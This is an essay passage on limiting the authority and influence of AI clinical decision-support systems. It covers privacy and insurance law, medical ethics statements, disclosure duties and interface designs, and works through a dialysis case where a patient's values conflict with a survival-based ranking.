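Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. It allows them if a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Decisions that use health data require either explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest. Someone who has consented may still contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

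Privacy law, then, would not stop the woman from letting a program choose for her. This fits the authority claim better than the accountability claim.

European privacy regulators have long said that token human involvement doesn't take a decision outside Article 22. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further, holding in a case about German credit scores that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A hospital that nearly always follows a program's ranking might face the same argument, though medicine differs enough from credit that it's hard to be sure.

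The rule in Article 22 may soon change. The European Commission proposed new wording for it in 2025 as part of a package to simplify EU data law. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' position on the whole package on 21 October, and White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that negotiations between the EU institutions come next.

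### State laws on insurance denials

Several US states require a person to make the decision, but only when that decision is an insurer's refusal to pay for care. Under California's law, in force since January 2025, only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may issue a denial based on medical necessity, and they must consider the patient's own history and circumstances. Arizona's law, in force since July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually, use independent medical judgment, and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. State laws like these generally don't apply to health plans that employers fund themselves.

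A doctor's signature does not ensure that the doctor reviewed the case. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had signed off on more than 300,000 denials in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. If the report was accurate, a doctor formally decided each case but had almost no time to review it. Arizona's wording would prohibit such sign-offs, but a regulator would need records, such as the time spent on each file, to prove a breach.

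| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Does it require real deliberation? |
|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance | Current, not binding | No; the software must make review possible |
| Article 14, EU AI Act | Applies to medical devices from 2 August 2028 | No; the overseer must be able to deliberate |
| Article 22, GDPR | In force, with changes under negotiation | Partly; a token signature isn't enough, unless an exception applies |
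| California and Arizona insurance laws | In force | Yes, for denials, though it is hard to check |

Even the strictest of these rules concern medical judgment, so an Arizona medical director could carefully consider whether dialysis is medically necessary without ever learning that the patient would rather be at home.

### What the medical associations ask of doctors

In a June 2021 statement on AI decision support, the German Medical Association's ethics commission insisted that nobody may delegate responsibility to the system. Doctors must check whether recommendations are plausible, and they remain responsible for the entire process of diagnosis and treatment.

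In *Clinical Decision Support Systems at the Intersection of Technology and Ethics*, Ziethmann, Elia and colleagues (2025) criticize the statement for leaving accountability vague. The statement calls for maintenance, auditing and research on explainability without saying who should do them. It also uses "manufacturer" for people who do very different jobs, such as collecting the data, training the model or building the application around it.

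This vagueness is a practical problem for doctors, because if they answer for the whole decision and nobody in particular has to audit the program, they will be held responsible for faults they couldn't have found. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that takes the impact. Ziethmann and colleagues would make manufacturers responsible for maintenance, which is a clear improvement. But they propose that manufacturers and research institutions collaborate on explainability research, which still leaves nobody to blame if the research never happens.

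According to Funer and Wiesing, the World Medical Association's international code of ethics, as revised in 2022, requires physicians to take responsibility for their individual decisions and not to alter sound judgments because of "instructions contrary to medical considerations". Such instructions would seem to include a hospital's order to accept whatever a program recommends. The association's separate statement on AI, revised in October 2025, calls for a "physician in the loop" who keeps the final authority.

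The American Medical Association also wants physicians to stay in charge, but it has said more about who should pay when something goes wrong. Under policy it adopted in 2019, liability should fall on whoever is best placed to know an AI system's risks and reduce them. Developers of autonomous systems should accept liability for the systems' failures and insure themselves against it. Anyone who makes a doctor use a system in a way that stops the doctor from reducing the risk should bear the liability.

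Dividing responsibility among developers, hospitals and doctors is convenient for doctors, but it is also a good way to handle a program that nobody on the ward can check. A developer can find a fault in the training data, a hospital can test the program on its own patients, and a doctor can find out whether the recommendation suits the patient being treated. Each would answer for the errors they could have caught.

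### Whether patients must be told

Under the American Medical Association's 2023 principles, the use of AI should be disclosed when it directly affects a patient's care. Since September 2025, Texas law has required practitioners to tell patients if they use AI for diagnosis. Berz argues that patients in England are entitled to know when a system plays a meaningful part in their diagnosis or treatment, especially if it largely replaces the doctor's judgment or makes up for a lack of expertise. If doctors know that the system performs worse for a group the patient belongs to, they may also have to disclose this as a material risk.

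Under the German statement, doctors' duty to inform the patient depends on whether the system is an independent method or merely a support. Ziethmann and colleagues point out that the statement otherwise treats these systems as support only, so it isn't clear when the duty would arise.

Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, rejects a general ethical duty to disclose. Most of the literature supports such a duty, and Frank Ursin and colleagues, for example, think that not disclosing "may amount to a form of deceit". Hatherley considers four kinds of argument for disclosure, based on risk, patients' rights, whether the information is material to the patient's decision, and autonomy, and finds none of them convincing.

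The argument from risk is that these programs can be biased or fail in a new hospital, so patients should be able to decide whether to accept the danger. Hatherley replies that hospitals shouldn't use unreliable programs at all. Asking patients to accept the risk shifts responsibility to them from the developers, regulators and hospitals who could have reduced that risk, and may give those parties an excuse when a patient is harmed. Hatherley also sees a double standard, since nobody expects doctors to warn patients about their unconscious biases.

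The argument from rights relies on Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm, who hold that patients may refuse the use of AI in their diagnosis or treatment planning. A patient who worries that a few companies will monopolise diagnosis, for instance, can't act on that worry unless someone tells her about the software. Hatherley answers that a right to act on every rational concern about society's future would be far too broad, because patients could then refuse any healthcare practice that gave them such a concern.

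Hatherley is persuasive about blanket notices. The woman learns almost nothing from a line on an admission form about the hospital's use of AI, and it could make it easier to blame her later for having agreed. But the objection to shifting responsibility is weaker when the program works as intended. A program that ranks treatments by survival isn't faulty, and testing won't make its ranking match her priorities.

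In *Data over dialogue*, Hatherley wanted doctors to explain the values built into a system's recommendations, which they can hardly do without mentioning the system. The woman's doctor probably needn't tell her that software summarised her chart if he has checked the summary. If the program's ranking influenced his advice, he should tell her that it put dialysis first because it counts months alive but not the days she would spend at the centre.

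## How to design limits on a system's authority

The law mostly leaves hospitals to decide which tasks a program may do by itself. In November 2026, Liu and Liu proposed a scheme for making that decision, with five levels of authority. The examples below apply the scheme to the dialysis case.

| Level | What the system may do | In the dialysis case |
|---|---|---|
| A0, information | Supply information | Summarise her blood tests |
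| A1, advice | Recommend or rank options | Put dialysis first |
| A2, execution after human confirmation | Prepare an action and carry it out once a person approves it for this patient | Draft the referral for surgery on her vein |
| A3, bounded delegated action | Act within set limits without approval in each case | Renew her blood-pressure drugs |
| A4, adaptive autonomous management | Manage care over time and adapt as it goes | Run her dialysis programme as her condition changes |

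An authority level applies to a single action in a given workflow, so one product can be at A0 when it summarises a chart and at A3 when it renews a prescription.

Liu and Liu mark two boundaries. At the first, between A1 and A2, the system starts preparing orders that are ready to run, so a person must explicitly authorise each one and know what it will do. Explicit authorisation matters because a drafted order needs only one click, whereas a doctor who has read advice still has to write the order. Delegation begins at the second boundary, between A2 and A3. Liu and Liu don't treat the higher levels as a goal and accept that A1 or A2 may remain the right level for a task.

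Utah is considering a simpler version. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft law with three classes, which the state's AI office posted for comment on 24 November. An assistive system takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides. A directive system acts under an approved protocol before a provider reviews the action. An "integrated autonomous" system works without meaningful review, meaning that no provider has to evaluate the specific output for the specific patient before the patient receives it. If doctors approve all of a program's outputs without reading them, the program might therefore belong in the autonomous class, even if the company sells it as an assistant.

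### A written scope for each task

Liu and Liu want hospitals to record each permission and its conditions in an "automation scope of practice". *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* (Pan, Liu and Liu, 2026) explains how to draw one up. The hospital splits the work into tasks and gives each a tier based on how risky and urgent it is, how easily someone can check the output, and how much the task relies on a physician's judgment of the context. Software may start routine follow-up scheduling by itself (tier 3), but it may only flag a drug dose that looks too high for a patient with failing kidneys (tier 2). Choosing a treatment is in tier 0, where the system may only supply information or options. Tasks move to a stricter tier if the patient becomes unstable, the data are incomplete or a mistake would be hard to reverse.

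For value conflicts, the most useful rule in Pan and colleagues' proposal is to require a review when an output conflicts with the patient's documented goals. That would protect someone who had written "no machines", but not the woman in the dialysis case, who hasn't written anything. A hospital would therefore also need to require a review of major treatment choices when the record contains no goals.

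*The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans, Porter and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting a system act alone on cases that meet set criteria and support clinicians on the rest. Agreement about the aim of treatment could be one of those criteria.

Liu and Liu's other document, the safety case, has to justify the permission by linking the system's authority to evidence from the setting where the hospital uses it and to the risks that remain. For a program that adjusts how much fluid the dialysis machine removes, the evidence might include how often patients' blood pressure fell during sessions. There would be no comparable evidence for a program that chose between dialysis and care at home.

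A system should lose some or all of a permission when the conditions for that permission fail. If the program that reorders the woman's medicines can't find a recent potassium result, it should withhold that order. If an audit finds that the program often overlooks such results, the hospital can downgrade it from A3 to A2, so that a doctor approves every order again. After an untested update, the hospital can suspend the program. A patient's change of mind should also count as a failed condition. If the woman says she is no longer sure about dialysis, the program that books her sessions should alert her doctor but not cancel sessions she still needs.

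Liu and Liu apply the scheme to existing and hypothetical systems only to show how the classification works. They leave independent researchers to find out whether different people would assign the same levels, how much work the scheme creates and whether it improves care.

### Influence without authority

In this scheme, the level depends on who authorises the action. Liu and Liu also describe how strongly a system influences a decision, but that doesn't affect its level. A program that puts dialysis at the top of the screen is therefore only at A1, even if nearly every doctor follows it. Yet it could settle the woman's value conflict, which a program at A3 that renews her blood-pressure drugs doesn't affect. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* also ranks systems mainly by their authority to act.

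A diabetes system from a hospital in Taiwan has strict limits on what it can do but few on how it can influence doctors. *DIASENTINEL* (Shueh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that estimates each patient's risk of developing type 2 diabetes within a year and writes a report with recommendations from American guidelines. It is designed not to prescribe drugs or specify doses. A second layer of checks flags errors in the report without changing the text, and the doctor can accept or override each flag. In a small test on made-up cases, the rule-based checks caught all 12 planted errors and raised no false alarms on 12 clean cases. A language model that checked recommendations against the guidelines caught 16 of 20 unsupported claims.

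The same program labels a patient "high risk" if her chance of diabetes is at least 5.6%. Among patients at that cut-off, about 17 will stay free of diabetes for every one who develops it, so the label makes sense only if a missed case is at least about 17 times as bad as a false alarm. The developers chose the cut-off by maximising the sum of sensitivity and specificity, which did not require anyone to judge whether that ratio was right. Withholding doses does not remove the value judgment built into the cut-off.

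A recommendation can change what doctors do even when they are free to dismiss it. *Respecting Human Autonomy in Critical Care Clinical Decision Support* (Hendriks, Willemsen and colleagues, 2021) points out that some doctors feel controlled by a recommendation and go against it, even when that makes treatment less safe.

### Before the program recommends anything

Designers can limit a system's influence by controlling when its recommendation appears. McDougall argued that a patient's values should shape the list of treatments from the start. Software could enforce this by hiding its recommendation until someone has entered what the patient wants.

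*PreCare* (2025) tested AI assistants that ask people about their values as they plan future care. Participants wrote significantly more with the assistants than without them, and rated the version with assistants better for exploring their values and for confidence in their decisions. Some said it made them consider things they had never thought of. But one felt pushed to answer quickly, with less time to think, and another preferred to see all the questions at once. The study was small, and it can't show whether anyone's later choices fitted their values better.

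A program can collect a patient's aims without using them. Basu gave the models standing instructions to integrate any stated preferences explicitly into their reasoning, but those preferences changed their recommendations only slightly. A program that asks for a patient's aims should therefore show what it would have recommended without them, so that the patient and doctor can see what difference the aims made.

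The software can also ask doctors to record their diagnosis and reasons before it shows them any advice. Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022), in *I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Doctor*, worry that doctors will wait for the machine's diagnosis and then adjust their own to avoid disagreeing with it. If doctors have already recorded a diagnosis, they can't change it unnoticed.

This remedy has drawbacks. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* reviews research showing that people who have to make a provisional decision first tend to accept fewer recommendations, right or wrong, and find such systems less useful. In one experiment under time pressure, non-experts who saw the advice first answered faster with similar accuracy. Rejecting good advice is a serious loss when the question is whether a child needs a blood transfusion, but it matters less in a value conflict, where the program has no right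 answer for the doctor to miss. The doctor may still cling to a first impression that has little to do with the patient, so the form should ask what the patient has told him she wants as well as which option he prefers.

People who write down their reasons can still be persuaded to change their minds. Sim and colleagues' participants recorded their decision about resuscitation and their reasons before each recommendation, and nine decisions still changed. Without that record, these reversals would have looked like ordinary agreement with the program. A doctor or relative who has such a record can ask the patient what changed her mind.

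### What the screen shows

The program could show the outcomes of each option side by side without ranking them. In the dialysis case, the two columns would list months alive, days at the centre and days in hospital. Even this display would steer people somewhat. Hendriks and colleagues cite a 1982 experiment in which most physicians preferred surgery when they read that 90% of patients survived it, but only half did when they read that 10% died. A fair screen would give both the survival rate and the death rate for each option.

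Leaving out the recommendation can also make decisions worse. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, clinicians decided whether injured children needed a transfusion or brain surgery. They were more often correct with information and a recommendation than with no AI, although some of the recommendations were wrong. Information alone brought no significant improvement, but the difference between the two kinds of support wasn't significant either, and there were only 35 clinicians. In another experiment the article cites, members of the public learned more about nutrition with an AI that explained without recommending than with no AI.

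A program for choices like dialysis could reasonably follow the approach used in the nutrition experiment. The trauma clinicians already knew their goal and had minutes to achieve it, but the woman considering dialysis needs to understand what she is choosing, because she can reconsider later and will have to live with her choice.

Where a ranking is useful, users could change the weights and see how the ranking changes. *ALMo* (2026) does something similar for internal radiotherapy of cervical cancer. Clinicians set aims and limits for the dose to the tumour and to nearby organs such as the bladder. When they change one, the program re-ranks the treatment plans, giving priority to those close to the new aim. If a clinician reviews the plans and leaves a setting alone, the program treats that as confirmation. This is risky for value conflicts, because a tired daughter who never touched a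 slider would appear to have endorsed the default. A safer design would have no default and show no ranking until she had set the slider.

*Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) reports that a similar method helped people choose AI-generated pictures for magazine covers more efficiently, effectively and confidently. This is weak evidence about decisions for patients. More confidence also isn't always good, because the daughter could adjust the weights until dialysis came first and then feel that the program had confirmed her view.

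The alternative, as *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) points out, is for somebody to fix the outcomes' weights or order of importance beforehand. One common method, the win ratio, compares pairs of patients on the most important outcome and moves to the next only if they tie. The paper cites work showing that the usual version can reverse the recommended treatment when patients differ. The proposed correction applies to individual patients but keeps the order of outcomes fixed, so even a personalised recommendation can rest on somebody else's priorities.

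### A system that listens for values

Hendriks and colleagues propose a more ambitious design for intensive care, where patients often can't speak and nobody has time to adjust sliders. Their "value-aware" system would follow doctors' and nurses' conversations to learn which values they are considering, and point out conflicts between those values or link them to what the patient or family has said. It would present the case as a story connecting the patient's earlier life, present condition and likely future. It would also set defaults to match her wishes. If she had a do-not-resuscitate order, for example, the system wouldn't start the resuscitation protocol by default, but staff could still start it easily.

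The change of default is sensible because it relies on something the patient decided. The rest of the design is more worrying. In the dialysis case, a system that recorded only the hospital's conversations would have what the mother told her doctor but not what she told her daughter, and its account would favour care at home. Hendriks and colleagues haven't tested the design, and they acknowledge that they don't yet know how to measure its success.

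### When the program should withhold a verdict

A program can also decline to name a winner while the ranking depends on a weight that is still open. The break-even calculation provides a rule for this. Take the original forecast of 24 months with dialysis and 12 without. Let *q* be what a month on dialysis is worth to the woman and *h* what a month at home is worth, where a month in full health counts as 1. She can't give exact numbers, but she puts *q* between 0.3 and 0.6 and *h* between 0.7 and 0.9. The program may name dialysis only if it wins on the weights least favourable to it:

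$$24\,q_{\min} > 12\,h_{\max}$$

It may name care at home only if

$$24\,q_{\max} < 12\,h_{\min}$$

The first condition fails because 24 × 0.3 = 7.2, which is less than 12 × 0.9 = 10.8. The second fails because 24 × 0.6 = 14.4, which is more than 12 × 0.7 = 8.4. So the program shows no winner. Instead, it shows her that if a month at home is worth 0.8 of a healthy month, dialysis scores higher only if a month on it is worth more than about 12 healthy days. Suppose she talks this over and decides that *q* is at least 0.5. Dialysis is then worth at least 12 healthy months and care at home at most 10.8, so the program can report that dialysis fits her answers.

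An uncertain forecast can also keep the program from reaching a verdict. If dialysis might give her anything from 18 to 30 months, its lowest value falls to 18 × 0.5 = 9, and the program has to stop again. But this time her doctor should look for better medical information before anyone asks her to think harder about her values. The program can tell the two situations apart by holding the forecasts at their central estimates and checking whether the highest-scoring option still depends on her weights.

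Engineers also handle uncertain weights with "robust optimisation", which always gives an answer. It protects against the worst case over a range of plausible weights. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) uses it to run hospital services. With the woman's first answers, dialysis scores 7.2 in the worst case and care at home 8.4, so this method would pick care at home. The method may suit a hospital planning its services, but using it to settle the conflict in her case would mean assuming that she wants to avoid the worst result, which she never said.

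Some evidence suggests that a program's advice is less reliable when several treatments are plausible. Before their experiment, Sivaraman and colleagues compared their sepsis program's recommendations with what doctors had done for 6,928 patients. Treatment that matched the recommendations was associated with better outcomes overall. For patients whose plausible treatments varied widely, the advantage was significantly smaller and may have been absent.

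The stopping rule's weakness is that it depends on how wide the range is. A wide enough range would prevent the program from ever making a recommendation, and a developer who wanted more recommendations could narrow it. The range should therefore come from what the patient says, or from the people who know her if she can't speak for herself. Nobody seems to have tested a rule of this kind with patients. As a rough alternative, a program could make no recommendation when doctors are badly split. With a cut-off of 70% agreement, it would have made none in 24 of Chandak and colleagues' 50 cases. But doctors may agree about a choice even when the patient's own values conflict over it.

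### Disagreeing with a system

If the program recommends something, the doctor needs a fair way to disagree. Kempt and colleagues separate disagreements from errors. Suppose a doctor copies the wrong treatment history from a patient's file, or a breast-cancer program misreads a scan and reports late-stage disease. In either case, the conflict ends once someone finds the error. But in a disagreement, the doctor may see no cancer while the program reports an early stage, and neither has made an identifiable error.

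They call a disagreement between doctor and program meaningful only if the doctor can see how the program could have reached its result from the evidence. The doctor then has the last word, including a "prerogative to be wrong", because a program can't bear responsibility. In return, he must give reasons for rejecting a reasonable suggestion, just as he couldn't ignore a colleague's second opinion. If he and the program agree and are both wrong, he remains responsible, though he may deserve less blame.

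These conditions suit diagnosis, but they need changes for a value conflict. The doctor can't disagree with "dialysis recommended" on the evidence alone, because the survival forecast behind it may be sound. He also has to see how much weight the program gave each value. The prerogative to be wrong should also belong mainly to the patient. Kempt and colleagues exclude questions of taste from meaningful disagreement, since purely personal reasons aren't open to debate. The woman's love of her own kitchen is such a reason, and she doesn't have to defend it. People can still debate whether the program represents her wishes correctly.

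### Patients as partners

*What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?* proposes that patients help interpret a system's output, instead of only stating preferences for the doctor to apply. It draws on the philosopher Onora O'Neill's reading of Kant, in which people who reason together treat one another as "fellow workers" whose contributions may be valid. The patient needs no medical training, because her role is to ask questions, and the doctor has to explain why he is relying on the program.

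According to the article, this should reduce automation bias. It cites research showing that people reasoned more carefully when they knew they would have to give reasons but didn't know what kind, and notes that only telling doctors about the bias has had little success. In the dialysis case, a patient's question, "Does it count the days I'd spend there?", would reveal what the ranking left out. Patients can also correct factual errors. If a program predicts that a patient will misuse opioids, her account of her pain should count as evidence, so that she doesn't lose the treatment because of a mistaken score.

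The article considers three objections to its ideal: that it asks too much of people who are ill, is too vague, and makes patients responsible for the outcome. It replies that people should interpret the ideal so that it fits with other concerns, such as efficiency and accuracy, and that the details should vary with the setting. Its answer to the third objection is that inviting someone to discuss reasons doesn't make her liable for the result. That is true, but a frightened patient may still blame herself for a question she never asked. The program could help by displaying a few good questions, starting with one about what its ranking leaves out.

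### When people still disagree

Some conflicts will remain, and the program should then refer them to a meeting of the people involved. It can supply the forecasts, the tie point and any recorded statements by the patient. The meeting should take place before the surgery on her vein, since the surgery is hard to reverse and *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* recommends that people review such steps first.

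The program shouldn't offer its own compromise. Suppose the daughter thinks her mother would value a month on dialysis at 0.6 and the doctor thinks 0.25. A program that averaged the two would get 0.425, just above the tie point of 0.4, and recommend dialysis. The daughter would get everything she wanted and the doctor nothing, even though averaging seems to treat them equally.

### The dialysis case, part by part

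| Part of the decision | What the system does | Where it stops | Who takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering facts | Summarises her records, lists missing tests and shows any dated statement about treatment | It finds no record of what she wants | The doctor asks her, and the daughter reports what she has heard |
| Predicting outcomes | Shows time alive, days at the centre and days in hospital for each option, unranked | The forecast is too uncertain, or she asks about something it can't predict | Her kidney doctor |
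| Deciding what matters and how much | Asks her to compare a month on dialysis with a month at home, and shows the tie point | Her answers fall on both sides of the tie point | The patient, talking with her daughter and doctor |
| Choosing | Shows which option fits her answers, with the weights beside it | Neither option wins on all the weights she accepts | The patient, or her daughter if she lacks capacity |
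| Carrying out | Drafts the surgical referral; later books sessions and renews drugs within limits | Before surgery, and whenever she expresses doubt | Her doctor |
| Answering for the result | Keeps a record of what it displayed, which weights it used and who decided | It can't justify the choice to the family | The doctor; the hospital and developer answer for faults in the program |

If she has capacity, the third row will probably take most of the time, and the program may never recommend anything. She might say that a month on dialysis is worth 10 healthy days in winter and 20 when her garden is in flower. Her doctor can work with both values, even if the program accepts only one.

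In the version where an infection has left the mother confused, the daughter gives the range instead, based on what her mother would have said. If she and the doctor disagree, they may not have time for several meetings. If nobody decides, a default will apply, and Hendriks and colleagues note that in critical care this is active treatment. A short trial of dialysis could be a reasonable way to gain time, because the infection may clear and the mother could then choose for herself. The trial needs an end date on which people decide again, and the booking software shouldn't be able to schedule sessions beyond it. Otherwise the trial could become ongoing treatment that nobody had chosen.

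### More work and less advice

The obvious objection is that clinicians don't have time for all this. They already must check alerts and document why they disagree with them. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* mentions ophthalmologists who disliked safeguards against bias because they added steps, such as justifying certain decisions. A doctor who has to record aims, reasons and weights for every patient will soon fill in the form without thinking about the answers.

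Zhai (2026), in *From digital servitude to AI residents*, replies that software should take over low-risk preparatory work, and hospitals should slow clinicians down only at high-risk points. In an invented example, a clinic makes 1,000 decisions a month, 20 of which involve a serious value conflict. Spending an extra half-hour on each of those 20 takes 10 hours, while software that saves one minute on each of the other 980 saves about 16 hours. The reply works only if the clinic uses the saved time for conversations about those 20 decisions instead of booking more patients. Pan and colleagues would also keep mandatory pauses for high-risk decisions, and monitor how often clinicians bypass the safeguards and how burdensome they find them.

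A more serious objection is that some patients want to be told what to do. About half of the adults in Levinson's survey preferred to leave the final decision to their doctor. A woman who asks for advice and gets two columns of figures may reasonably feel abandoned.

*AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems as a Patient-Power-Up* (Parsons, Adams and Engelberts, 2025), an article for a Dutch network of technical universities, describes good support as scaffolding. A patient can rely on other people and on software and remain autonomous, as long as the decision still feels like her own. The article warns against presenting one option as inherently superior. For an elderly patient with a broken hip, surgery often seems the logical choice, but frail patients with little time left to live report similar quality of life when doctors concentrate on comfort instead. This approach leaves room for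 advice, but whether a decision feels like the patient's own is a weak test, because patients steered into a choice by a program may feel the same way.

Barring the program from giving unrequested verdicts needn't stop the patient from asking for one. If she asks, the program can show her that dialysis is the better choice if she values a month on it more than about 12 healthy days, and that care at home is better if she values it less. If she still wants a single answer, her doctor can give his own and explain it. The program could also give one and show the weights it assumed. If it didn't, she could ask a general chatbot, which would probably pick an option without showing her any weights.
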